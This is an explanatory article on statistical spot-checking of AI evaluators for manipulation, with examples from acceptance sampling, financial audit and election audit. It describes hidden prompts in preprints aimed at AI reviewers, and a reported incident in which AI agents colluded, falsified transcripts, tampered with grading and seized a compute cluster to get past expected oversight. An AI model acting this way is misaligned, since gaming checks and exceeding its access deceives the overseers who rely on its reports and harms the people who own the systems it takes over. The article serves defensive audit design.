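# How Much Human Spot-Checking Is Enough to Catch a Compromised AI Evaluator

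## What is a compromised AI evaluator, and why can high agreement with humans miss it?

An AI evaluator, or AI judge, is an AI system that judges work by people or other AI systems. Most current ones are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An operator gives the model an item to judge, instructions, scoring criteria and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model returns a mark, a pass or fail, a preference or a ranking. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of the security of these systems and lists several uses for them, including scoring other models, labelling and filtering data, and monitoring AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

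Examiners can use the same technique to mark written answers. AI developers use it to compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They also use it in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. The evaluator's verdict is the reward, so the model being trained learns from any wrong verdict. People in scientific publishing also use AI judges, often without saying so. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference.

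People recheck only some of these verdicts, mostly because of cost. The Stanford researcher Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that expert ratings are slow and expensive, while a model's ratings cost next to nothing. An organisation that had a person judge every item again would have little reason to use the model at all. In a human check, a person judges an item again and compares the result with the model's verdict. The audit rate is the share of verdicts that are checked this way.

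The fraction that humans check need not be random. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a system in which three language models review every submission and human experts recheck only papers that score above 4.0. This focuses human effort where an undeserved acceptance would do harm, but if someone found a way to lower a rival's score to 4.0 or below, no human would recheck that paper.

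### Where the influence enters

An evaluator is compromised when someone or something deliberately steers some of its verdicts. A verdict changed this way is a manipulated verdict. The steering can happen at several points, and where it happens affects what a human checker can see.

The most accessible point of attack is the item being judged. A person who submits an essay, a paper or a piece of code can include something that sways the evaluator but that a human reader would ignore or never notice. This requires no access to the evaluator, so anyone who submits work can try it.

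An evaluator can also be compromised during training. Someone tampers with the examples or ratings it learns from, and the trained evaluator then favours certain items, possibly only when a particular feature is present. Its other verdicts are as good as they would have been without the tampering.

An evaluator can also be compromised through its settings and records, even if the model that gives the verdicts is sound. A person or an AI agent with access to the surrounding system can change the instructions, the pass mark, the scoring code or the stored results. A human who then rechecks the evaluation from the altered record doesn't see the original.

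Finally, training may have left the evaluator with a tendency to pass work that serves some end its operators did not choose. It might, for example, go easy on other copies of itself. Whether this is "deliberate" is debatable, but what matters to the person checking is that the wrong verdicts are selective and all serve the same end. Such a tendency can be hard to find from outside. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an earlier exercise in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions and read its answers did not. A human who rechecks verdicts is much closer to the second team's position.

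A compromise differs from an evaluator's ordinary faults, which include random error and steady bias. With random error, the same essay might get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, but over many essays the overshoots and undershoots roughly cancel. Steady bias shifts every verdict of a certain sort in the same direction. The standard example is position bias, in which a model comparing two answers favours one because of the order in which they appear. Al Masoud and colleagues treat it as a reliability problem. Nobody intends it, and anyone can measure it by swapping the order and counting how often the verdict changes.

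Errors caused by manipulation all help the same party, so they do not cancel out, and they may be too few to shift an average noticeably. A single manipulated verdict can look exactly like a random error, since either can be a score that seems too high. One disagreement between a person and the AI evaluator therefore seldom shows which of the two occurred.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

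In July 2025, reporters at *Nikkei Asia* found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favourable report. The text was invisible to an ordinary reader, as Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows with a screen recording of one paper. Most of the papers came from computer science departments, at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. A commentary from the same month, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), puts the count at 18.

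Both numbers are lower bounds. The commentary's count came from searching for phrases already known to occur in such instructions, which would miss any paper that worded them differently. The commentary also points out that researchers could insert the text while a paper is under review and remove it before publication. No one knows how many verdicts changed, either. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* repeats *Nature*'s caution that it is unclear how often AI reviewers act on such text. The case therefore documents attempts at manipulation but not its prevalence, which from here on means the share of all verdicts that are manipulated.

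A professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said one of the papers would be withdrawn, The Decoder reports. Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a response to reviewers who themselves use AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects that defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. This seems right, since catching lazy reviewers only requires a prompt that reveals a machine read the paper, not one that requests praise.

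The large machine-learning conferences responded with penalties. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* reports that the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires reviewers to disclose any use of language models and holds them responsible for what the models write. ICLR treats hidden instructions as collusion and can hold both authors and reviewers accountable. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) can reject, without review, all submissions by an offending author and their coauthors. These rules increase the penalty for being caught without making detection more likely, since detection depends on someone checking.

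### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The second case involved AI agents rather than a human cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating with one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

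Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the benchmark's required proof of success without doing the task. They did not rely on it because they expected a second check, in which a model would read the transcript of each run and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The agents' joint projects were still aimed at getting past it. They looked into swapping the software they were supposed to break into, falsifying transcripts and logs, and tampering with the grading itself.

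Some of this worked. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. That figure counts altered transcripts, not altered scores. The transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so we can infer little from the figure about OpenAI's evaluations in general.

The agents also tampered with the test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in one evaluation run planted a doctored copy of a benchmark's software under a trusted name in an internal store. If the test machine had loaded that copy, the agent could have completed its task by controlling its own target. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it. On 19 July, agents in a separate run regained administrator access to the same store and from there took control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers.

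A security tool alerted OpenAI on 19 July after picking up unusual account activity. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had already led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. None of this depended on a person regrading an agent's work and disputing the score, as a spot-check would.

The outside inquiry also had limits. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR adds that the investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves. There were more than a thousand, each extremely long, so even this investigation of evaluation tampering had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. The investigators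 describe those agents as often unreliable.

### How people usually validate an AI judge

An organisation normally tests an AI evaluator against human ratings before trusting it. It treats those ratings as the gold standard and judges the evaluator mainly by how closely its verdicts match them. According to Kim, experts usually rate a convenience sample, meaning whatever items are at hand, and someone computes the agreement between their ratings and the evaluator's. If the agreement clears a chosen threshold, the evaluator takes over and the human ratings drop out of use.

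Kim objects that high agreement does not establish that the machine is rating the same quality as the humans, and that a single overall figure can hide wide variation. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues that compared experts and language models on 21 aspects of empathic communication and found weighted kappa values from 0.17 to 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.) Kim adds that people seldom justify the size of the validation sample, and knows of no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review.

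Manipulation adds two difficulties that would remain even with a large, well-drawn sample. First, validation happens before the evaluator goes into use, and a doctored submission or a changed setting may arrive months later. Second, a convenience sample probably contains no items from people who were trying to cheat, since they had nothing to gain at that stage.

### Measuring an average and catching a rare event

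Suppose an evaluator gives 10,000 pass-or-fail verdicts and a careful human would agree with 9,000 of them. Many organisations would accept this 90% agreement. Now someone manipulates 20 verdicts, a prevalence of 0.2%. In the worst case, the human would have agreed with all 20 original verdicts and disagrees with all 20 manipulated ones, so agreement falls to 89.8%. In general, if *m* of *N* verdicts are manipulated, agreement can change by at most *m*/*N*. It changes less if the human would have disagreed with some of the original verdicts.

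No realistic spot-check can detect a change of that size. With 500 randomly chosen human checks, the margin of error on a 90% agreement rate is about plus or minus 2.6 points, thirteen times the largest shift the manipulation could cause. To measure agreement to within 0.2 points, people would have to recheck about 9,000 of the 10,000 verdicts. Even if they rechecked them all, they couldn't tell from the agreement rate whether the evaluator was compromised, because 89.8% is ordinary for an honest evaluator and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the interference.

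Those same 500 checks are much more useful when the aim is to find a single manipulated verdict. On average they will include one of the 20, and the chance that they include at least one is about 64%. If the checkers always recognise a manipulated verdict, 64% is also the plan's detection probability, which is the chance that it finds at least one manipulated verdict when a stated number exist. That chance grows with the number of checks according to simple probability, and it has little to do with how precisely the checks estimate an average.

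Even when the sample includes the manipulated verdict, checkers can fail to recognize it. The 500 checks will produce about 51 disagreements, of which one is the manipulation and 50 are honest disagreements, the kind that arise between any careful human and any sound evaluator. Counting the disagreements won't show which one is the manipulation, and treating them all as signs of tampering would raise about 50 false alarms. To detect the manipulation, someone has to go back to the individual disagreements and work out why they occurred, a step that an agreement study leaves out.

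Goyal and colleagues offer some experimental support for treating these as separate tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the computing power, and the depth of access to the audited model's internals. In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In another, it had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to some other input. More queries and computing power helped most with estimating the gap, while access to the internals was decisive for detecting substituted answers. The result applies only loosely to human checks of a large language model, because the auditors were neural networks and the audited models were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. But it is evidence against assuming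 that a sample good enough to estimate an average is also good enough to detect cheating.

The agreement figure is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether an evaluator's average score can stand in for a human average, because 20 bad verdicts in 10,000 hardly change the average. They matter when they are concentrated on one model. Suppose the 10,000 verdicts come from a benchmark that compares 100 models on 100 tasks each, and all 20 manipulated verdicts turn a fail into a pass for the same model. Its score rises by 20 points, perhaps enough to move it from the middle of the table to the top. The manipulated verdicts are still only 0.2% of the total, but they make up 20% of that model's verdicts, so a person who rechecked ten of that model's verdicts at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that was manipulated.

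## How many random checks does it take to catch a rare manipulation?

Simple probability gives the number of checks needed if checkers recognise every manipulated verdict they see. Real checkers miss some, so they need more checks, and the figures for a perfect checker are a minimum. These figures also apply only to random checks, in which every verdict is equally likely to be picked.

### From prevalence to a number of checks

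Suppose someone has manipulated 1% of a very large set of verdicts. A single random check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest verdict. Two checks both land on honest verdicts with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For 100 checks the figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of hitting at least one manipulated verdict. In general, with prevalence *p* and *n* checks:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

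To find how many checks a plan needs, the operator first decides what chance of missing the manipulation, *b*, is acceptable. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result rounds up to a whole number. For 95% detection, *b* is 0.05.

| Prevalence | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
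|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When manipulation is ten times rarer, finding it takes about ten times as many checks. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more checks. At ten minutes per check, 299 checks take about 50 hours, while 29,956 would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work.

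The checks can be spread over time. If a manipulation's prevalence stays at 0.1%, an operator who makes 100 random checks a week has a 95% chance of finding it within 30 weeks, but the manipulation can continue until it is found.

### What a clean sample shows

The same formula can be used in reverse to set an upper limit on how much manipulation could remain after someone checks *n* verdicts and finds nothing wrong. The usual limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

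If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 1% at that level of confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

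For the 10,000 verdicts in the earlier example, 500 clean checks put the limit at 0.6%, or about 60 manipulated verdicts. That is three times the 20 that moved one model from the middle of a benchmark table to the top. Ruling out a prevalence above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks.

The limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper 95% bound, chosen out of caution, can backfire when it is used in further calculations. For example, an operator might multiply 0.6% by 10,000 and plan for 60 manipulated verdicts, although 60 is close to the top of the range consistent with the sample. The paper recommends Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each prevalence seemed before the checks) and updates it with the results.

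The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when the sample is clean. If every prevalence from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 500 clean checks is about 0.2%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when claiming no prior knowledge, it is about 0.1%. The paper therefore favours priors based on real information. Little such information exists about tampering with AI evaluators, because the known cases show that attempts happen but not how common they are. The rule of three is still useful for deciding whether a sample was large enough to rule out a given prevalence.

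### When the batch is small

The formula assumes a set of verdicts so large that removing the checked ones doesn't change the prevalence among the rest. In a batch of 10,000 with one manipulated verdict, the prevalence is 0.01%, for which the table above gives 29,956 checks. That number is too high, because checking all 10,000 verdicts would be certain to find the manipulated one.

The absurdity disappears once the calculation accounts for nobody checking the same verdict twice. Each check that finds an honest verdict leaves fewer honest ones in the pool, so the next check is slightly more likely to find a manipulated one. *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing* (McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues, 2007) works through an example from elections, where officials recount the paper ballots of randomly chosen precincts by hand. If 100 of 500 precincts contain miscounts and officials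 recount 20, the chance of missing them all is 400/500 × 399/499 × … × 381/481, or about 1.05%. The simpler formula gives 0.8²⁰, or about 1.15%.

Probabilities of this kind follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite set. With *m* manipulated verdicts in a batch of *N*, the chance that *n* checks miss all of them is:

(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … , with *m* factors in all

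Each factor is the chance that one more manipulated verdict falls among the unchecked ones, given that the previous ones did. With a single manipulated verdict there is only one factor, so the chance of missing it is the share of verdicts left unchecked. To have a 95% chance of finding it, people must check 95% of the batch. With ten manipulated verdicts there are ten factors, and the chance of missing all ten falls to 5% at 2,588 checks.

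| Manipulated verdicts among 10,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 2 | 7,764 | 78% |
| 5 | 4,507 | 45% |
| 10 | 2,588 | 26% |
| 20 | 1,390 | 14% |
| 100 | 294 | 3% |

The correction matters most when few verdicts are manipulated. It saves five checks when 100 of 10,000 verdicts are manipulated and about 400 when ten are, but the 2,588 checks still needed in the second case are more than most operators would pay for. A manipulator who needs to change only one or two verdicts is practically safe from random checks, however conscientious the checkers are. McCarthy and colleagues note the same difficulty in elections, where errors confined to a few precincts are the hardest for a small random sample to find.

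### Why a fixed percentage protects unevenly

Many organisations set an audit rate, such as 5% of every batch, instead of a number of checks. A fixed rate protects small batches much less than large ones. Suppose 1% of the verdicts in every batch are manipulated. In a batch of 200, the 5% rule means ten checks, with about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two manipulated verdicts. In a batch of 1,000, it means 50 checks and a 40% chance of finding at least one. In a batch of 10,000, it means 500 checks and a chance above 99%, although 294 checks would have been enough for 95%.

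US election law has had the same problem. At the time of McCarthy and colleagues' paper, several bills would have required hand counts in 2% to 10% of precincts. The paper compares auditing 10% of precincts with auditing a fixed number, 60, when 8% of precincts contain miscounts. In a jurisdiction of 100 precincts, the 10% audit has less than a 60% chance of finding a miscount. The 60-precinct audit has at least a 99% chance in a jurisdiction of any size. In a jurisdiction of 1,000 precincts, the 10% audit requires 100 hand counts but is only slightly more likely to find a miscount than the 60-precinct audit.

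McCarthy and colleagues put a typical congressional district at 500 precincts or fewer and a statewide race in California at about 22,000. A 2% audit would cover 10 precincts in a 500-precinct district and 440 in California. If 8% of precincts were miscounted, the district audit would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one of them, and the California audit would be practically certain to. The MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research on fixed-percentage audits and concluded that state laws do not seem to rest on rigorously defended criteria.

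A percentage rule does protect small and large batches almost equally if the number of manipulated verdicts stays the same. At an audit rate of 5%, a single manipulated verdict has a 5% chance of being checked, whether the batch contains 200 verdicts or 200,000. With ten manipulated verdicts, the checkers have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. With 59, the chance reaches 95%. The same number appears in the first row of the first table because the formula has the same form, with the audit rate in place of the prevalence. On average, 19 manipulated verdicts get through before the checkers find one.

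Checking a fixed percentage suits an exam board that wants every cheating candidate to face the same risk of being caught. It is less useful to an operator deciding whether to trust a whole batch, because the number of checks needed depends on how much manipulation the batch could contain without serious harm.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers faced this decision a century ago. The Bell telephone system bought and made components in enormous numbers, and Dodge and Romig of Bell Laboratories described a way to inspect products in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). Their method, now called acceptance sampling, applies to lots, which are batches that come from the same source under the same essential conditions. An inspector counts the defective pieces in a random sample from the lot. If the count does not exceed a limit called the acceptance number, the inspector accepts the lot.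 Otherwise the inspector examines every remaining piece.

Dodge and Romig saw that a buyer's risk of receiving a bad lot depends on how likely the producer is to submit one and how likely the inspector is to pass it. They left the producer's behaviour out of their definition of risk because nobody could be sure it would stay the same. They defined the consumer's risk as the chance that an inspector passes a bad lot, and they set a limit on it that holds however often bad lots arrive.

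This kind of guarantee is useful for an AI evaluator because it holds however often someone tampers with the evaluator, and nobody knows how often that will be. The chance that an accepted batch is compromised is a different number, which depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a plan misses a compromise 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If one batch in 100 is compromised, about one accepted batch in 2,000 will be too. If half of all batches are compromised, one accepted batch in 21 will be.

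The Second World War did much to spread the method, because the US military had to check the quality of huge amounts of material. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) describes how the wartime plans became the military standard MIL-STD-105 and lists Dodge among the leading contributors. The US military cancelled the standard in February 1995 and referred buyers to civilian standards (EverySpec, *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard*, 1995).

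*Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the international standard back to MIL-STD-105. The current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), came out in January 2026 and replaced the 1999 edition. It applies to records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so its methods could in principle cover a series of batches of AI verdicts. It also has rules for switching between lighter and heavier inspection.

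### How a plan divides the risk

The designer of a plan has to choose two defect rates. The acceptable quality limit (AQL) is the highest average defect rate that still counts as good, and the plan should accept nearly every lot at that rate. The lot tolerance per cent defective (LTPD) is a rate the buyer finds unacceptable, and the plan should reject nearly every lot at that rate. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot at the AQL, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one at the LTPD. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% as the standard value for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

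An operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a plan accepts a lot against the lot's defect rate. The textbook's example is a plan that samples 134 pieces from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than 3 of them are defective. It accepts 96.6% of lots with a 1% defect rate and 7.8% of lots with a 5% defect rate. Only full inspection would produce a perfect curve, accepting every lot with a defect rate up to the AQL and rejecting every lot above it.

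With a fixed number of checks, reducing the producer's risk increases the consumer's risk and vice versa, so an operator who wants to reduce both needs more checks. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, shows this trade-off with 50 tests meant to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. With an acceptance number of 6, the producer's risk is 23% and the consumer's risk is about 10%. Raising the acceptance number to 7 cuts the producer's risk to about 12% but increases the consumer's risk to 19%.

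The choice of acceptance number matters even more when defects are rare. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compare plans for lots of 1,000 that all have about a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects. One takes 75 pieces and tolerates no defects. Another takes 170 and tolerates two. The hypergeometric distribution gives these points on their curves:

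| Defective items in a lot of 1,000 | Chance of acceptance: 75 checks, none allowed | Chance of acceptance: 170 checks, two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 76.7% |
| 20 | 20.7% | 31.2% |
| 30 | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The curves meet at about 30 defects, the level that both plans are designed to reject. For a factory, the plan that tolerates two defects is better. Dodge and Romig assume that 0.45% of the pieces from a production line are normally defective. At that rate, the zero-acceptance plan fails 28.7% of lots and the tolerant plan fails 4.2%, and every failed lot needs a full inspection. Including those full inspections, the zero-acceptance plan requires inspecting an average of 340 pieces per lot and the tolerant plan 205, even though the tolerant plan's samples are more than twice as large.

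The tolerant plan is a bad choice for an operator looking for manipulation. If the batch contains one or two manipulated verdicts, the plan always accepts it, even if the checkers find every one. With five, 170 checks have about a 61% chance of including at least one, but the plan accepts the batch 96% of the time, so it usually accepts the batch even when the checks include a manipulated verdict.

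The economic argument for tolerating some defects is also weaker here because a sound evaluator, unlike a production line, has no normal defect rate. If checkers never mistake an honest verdict for a manipulated one, a zero-acceptance plan never rejects a sound batch (its producer's risk is zero). This holds only if checkers count nothing but manipulation as a defect. If they counted every honest disagreement too, and these made up 10% of verdicts, a sample of 75 would contain no defects in only about one batch in 2,700.

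Parts of industry have also moved towards zero acceptance, for reasons that have little to do with cheating. An aerospace guideline, SAE's *Statistical Product Acceptance Requirements Using Attribute or Variable Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans*, allows zero-acceptance plans alongside the traditional tables. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* follows a policy of removing acceptable quality levels from specifications. Contractors are expected to deliver products that conform to requirements, and the standard describes sampling alone as an inefficient way to demonstrate conformance.

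### Where the comparison with factories fails

A tolerable defect rate is the hardest part of acceptance sampling to apply to AI evaluators. Dodge and Romig wrote in 1929 that sampling suits only products that need not conform completely, and that otherwise every piece has to be inspected. A telephone company could accept a few bad parts per thousand because later inspections would catch them or replacing them was cheap. But the harm from manipulation depends on which verdicts changed, as in the benchmark example, and a batch-wide rate doesn't show that. An operator can still use the formulas by replacing the LTPD with the smallest number of manipulated verdicts that would do serious harm. If that number is one, sampling cannot give much protection.

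Factory plans also assume that inspectors never overlook a defect, as Dodge and Romig say outright of their own calculations. That is a reasonable simplification for machine parts, which are either the right size or not and aren't designed to fool the gauge. But a manipulator has every reason to choose changes that look like ordinary judgement calls, such as raising a borderline essay by one mark. Assuming a perfect checker is therefore much more optimistic for AI verdicts than for machine parts, and human error can considerably increase the number of checks needed.

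Past performance is also a poorer guide to manipulation than to manufacturing defects. ISO intends its standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and asks users to treat different processes separately. Dodge and Romig used a line's usual defect rate to find the plan that required the least inspection, though their guarantee did not depend on that rate. Manipulation has no usual rate, and it can start on any day. A clean sample from Monday's verdicts gives no assurance about Friday's if someone changed the evaluator's instructions on Wednesday.

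The incentives also differ. According to ISO, its scheme works because rejected lots put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep quality up. The producer can respond by fixing the production line. When a candidate manipulates an AI examiner, rejecting the batch burdens the exam board and delays results for all the honest candidates, while the cheat may lose only the false mark.

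### Why random selection still works

The detection probabilities still hold, apart from the allowance for checker error, because they do not depend on why a verdict is wrong or where it sits in the batch. In a simple random sample, every set of *n* verdicts is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of missing *m* altered verdicts is the same whichever *m* they are. A manipulator who changes ten verdicts in 10,000 therefore faces the same 95% chance of detection from 2,588 random checks whether the ten are consecutive, scattered or all in favour of one person. As McCarthy and colleagues put it, audits can detect accidental and malicious errors equally well.

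This holds even if the batch is not uniform, because the checked verdicts are drawn from it at random. Uniformity matters when someone uses the sample to draw conclusions about verdicts outside the batch.

Other ways of picking verdicts lack this protection. If a checker rechecks every twentieth verdict, starting with the twentieth, the checks will never catch a manipulator who changes only odd-numbered verdicts. This 5% sample is about as good as a random one if errors fall at random, but a manipulator can choose where to put them. Rechecking the first 500 verdicts of the month, or whichever ones are convenient, has the same weakness. To avoid it, Dodge and Romig describe numbering identical chips to match the pieces in the lot, mixing them thoroughly in a bowl and drawing as many as the sample requires. A computer's random number generator works too, if the manipulator can neither predict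 nor influence it.

The guarantee holds for any placement of the manipulated verdicts, but only if all verdicts are final before the draw. McCarthy and colleagues therefore have officials choose precincts only after publishing the unofficial count for every precinct. If an operator drew the sample first and the list leaked, a manipulator could avoid the verdicts on it. The operator must also draw from every verdict that counts. If late submissions or appeals go into a separate file that nobody samples, a manipulated verdict in that file has no chance of being checked.

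## How should the number of checks depend on what is at stake?

To choose a sample size, an operator first has to decide how many manipulated verdicts would do serious harm. Financial auditors and election officials face the same problem, and both have methods for calculating the number of checks from the stakes. Auditors start from the amount of money that could be wrong without misleading people who rely on the accounts, and election officials start from the size of the winner's lead.

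### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Its central quantity is tolerable misstatement, the largest error, accidental or fraudulent, that an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. Many other countries use versions of International Standard on Auditing 530, and the current British version is the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025).

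Tolerable misstatement is a sum of money, so a sample that gives every invoice the same chance of selection is a poor fit. One false invoice for $40,000 matters more than 50 false invoices for $100 each. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook for audits of US federal agencies, describes an alternative called monetary unit sampling, in which every dollar in the account has an equal chance of selection. The auditor picks dollars at random and checks the whole invoice each one belongs to, so on each draw a $10,000 invoice is 20 times as likely to come up as a $500 invoice.

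For 95% confidence, when the auditor finds no errors, the sample size is:

*n* = 3.0 × total value / tolerable misstatement

The 3.0 is the 3 in the rule of three. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* has figures that follow the same rule, reprinted from the audit guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The guide's latest edition, *Audit Sampling* (2025), also covers monetary unit sampling.

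For an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the formula gives a sample of 3.0 × 1,000,000 / 50,000, or 60 individual dollars. If $50,000 of the account is false, each draw has a 5% chance of landing on a false dollar, and all 60 draws miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Halving the tolerable misstatement doubles the sample. The number of invoices has almost no effect on the sample size unless there are very few.

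Many false invoices are only partly false. If a supplier bills $1,000 for $800 of work, the auditor will find the error by drawing any of the 1,000 dollars, including the 800 billed correctly, so the real chance of detection is higher than the formula implies. This does not hold if an invoice can be wrong by more than its recorded amount, so GAO recommends the method mainly for finding overstatements, in accounts where no error can exceed the amount on the item.

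That restriction matters to anyone who samples AI verdicts in the same way. Suppose an exam board draws marks at random, as an auditor draws dollars, and rechecks the answer each mark belongs to. Each draw is then ten times as likely to pick an essay that received 20 marks as a short answer that received 2, which makes sense if the board is worried about inflated marks. But if someone has pushed a rival's essay down to zero, it has no marks to draw and will never be rechecked. The board can avoid this by weighting each answer by the marks available for it, because its mark can't be wrong by more than that in either direction.

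### Dividing the risk among several safeguards

Sixty is the sample size for an auditor with no other evidence about the account. Usually there is some, because the company has its own controls and the auditor also compares the figures with what past years or other data would predict. PCAOB describes how these fit together with a formula known as the audit risk model:

*AR* = *IR* × *CR* × *AP* × *TD*

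Audit risk (*AR*) is the chance, which the auditor chooses in advance, that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement exists and nobody catches it. Inherent risk (*IR*) is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk (*CR*) is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk, the chance that the auditor misses the error, has two factors. *AP* is the chance that the comparisons with other data fail to reveal it, and *TD* is the chance that the sample then does not reveal it either.

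The auditor estimates the first three factors on the right and solves for *TD*. The table applies the PCAOB's figures for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100% to the $1 million account. The factor of 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 1/*TD*, so it falls as *TD* rises.

| Control risk | Risk that comparisons miss the error | Risk allowed for the sample (*TD*) | Factor | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
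| 100% | 100% | 5% | 3.0 | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 2.3 | 46 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 1.6 | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 1.1 | 22 |

If the control risk is 10% and the risk for the comparisons is 30%, their product is 3%, which is already below 5%, so the model requires no sample.

An operator of an AI evaluator could use the same reasoning. Access controls and automatic scans for hidden text would take the place of a company's controls, and human checks would be the sample. If the operator believed the other safeguards would stop two in three manipulations, human checks could miss 15% of the rest and the overall risk would still be 5%. At a prevalence of 1%, the operator would then need 189 random checks instead of 299.

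The "two in three" is hard to justify. PCAOB presents the model as an aid to judgement that leaves some factors out, and the percentages are the auditor's own estimates. They are also conditional, because *AP* is the chance of missing an error that has already slipped past the company's controls. For accidental errors, past audits may help estimate this chance. But someone who has deliberately got round one safeguard has probably thought about the next, and an intruder with administrator access may be able to switch off both. In the OpenAI incident, the review that the agents were trying to get past apparently did not exist. Until an operator has tested its other safeguards against deliberate attempts to bypass them, it is prudent to set every factor except *TD* at 100% and make the full number of checks.

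### Auditing an election

Accounts can be slightly wrong and still be useful, but an election result must name the right winner, and a risk-limiting audit tests only whether it does. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the announced outcome is wrong. Like Dodge and Romig's consumer's risk, this guarantee does not depend on how often bad results occur.

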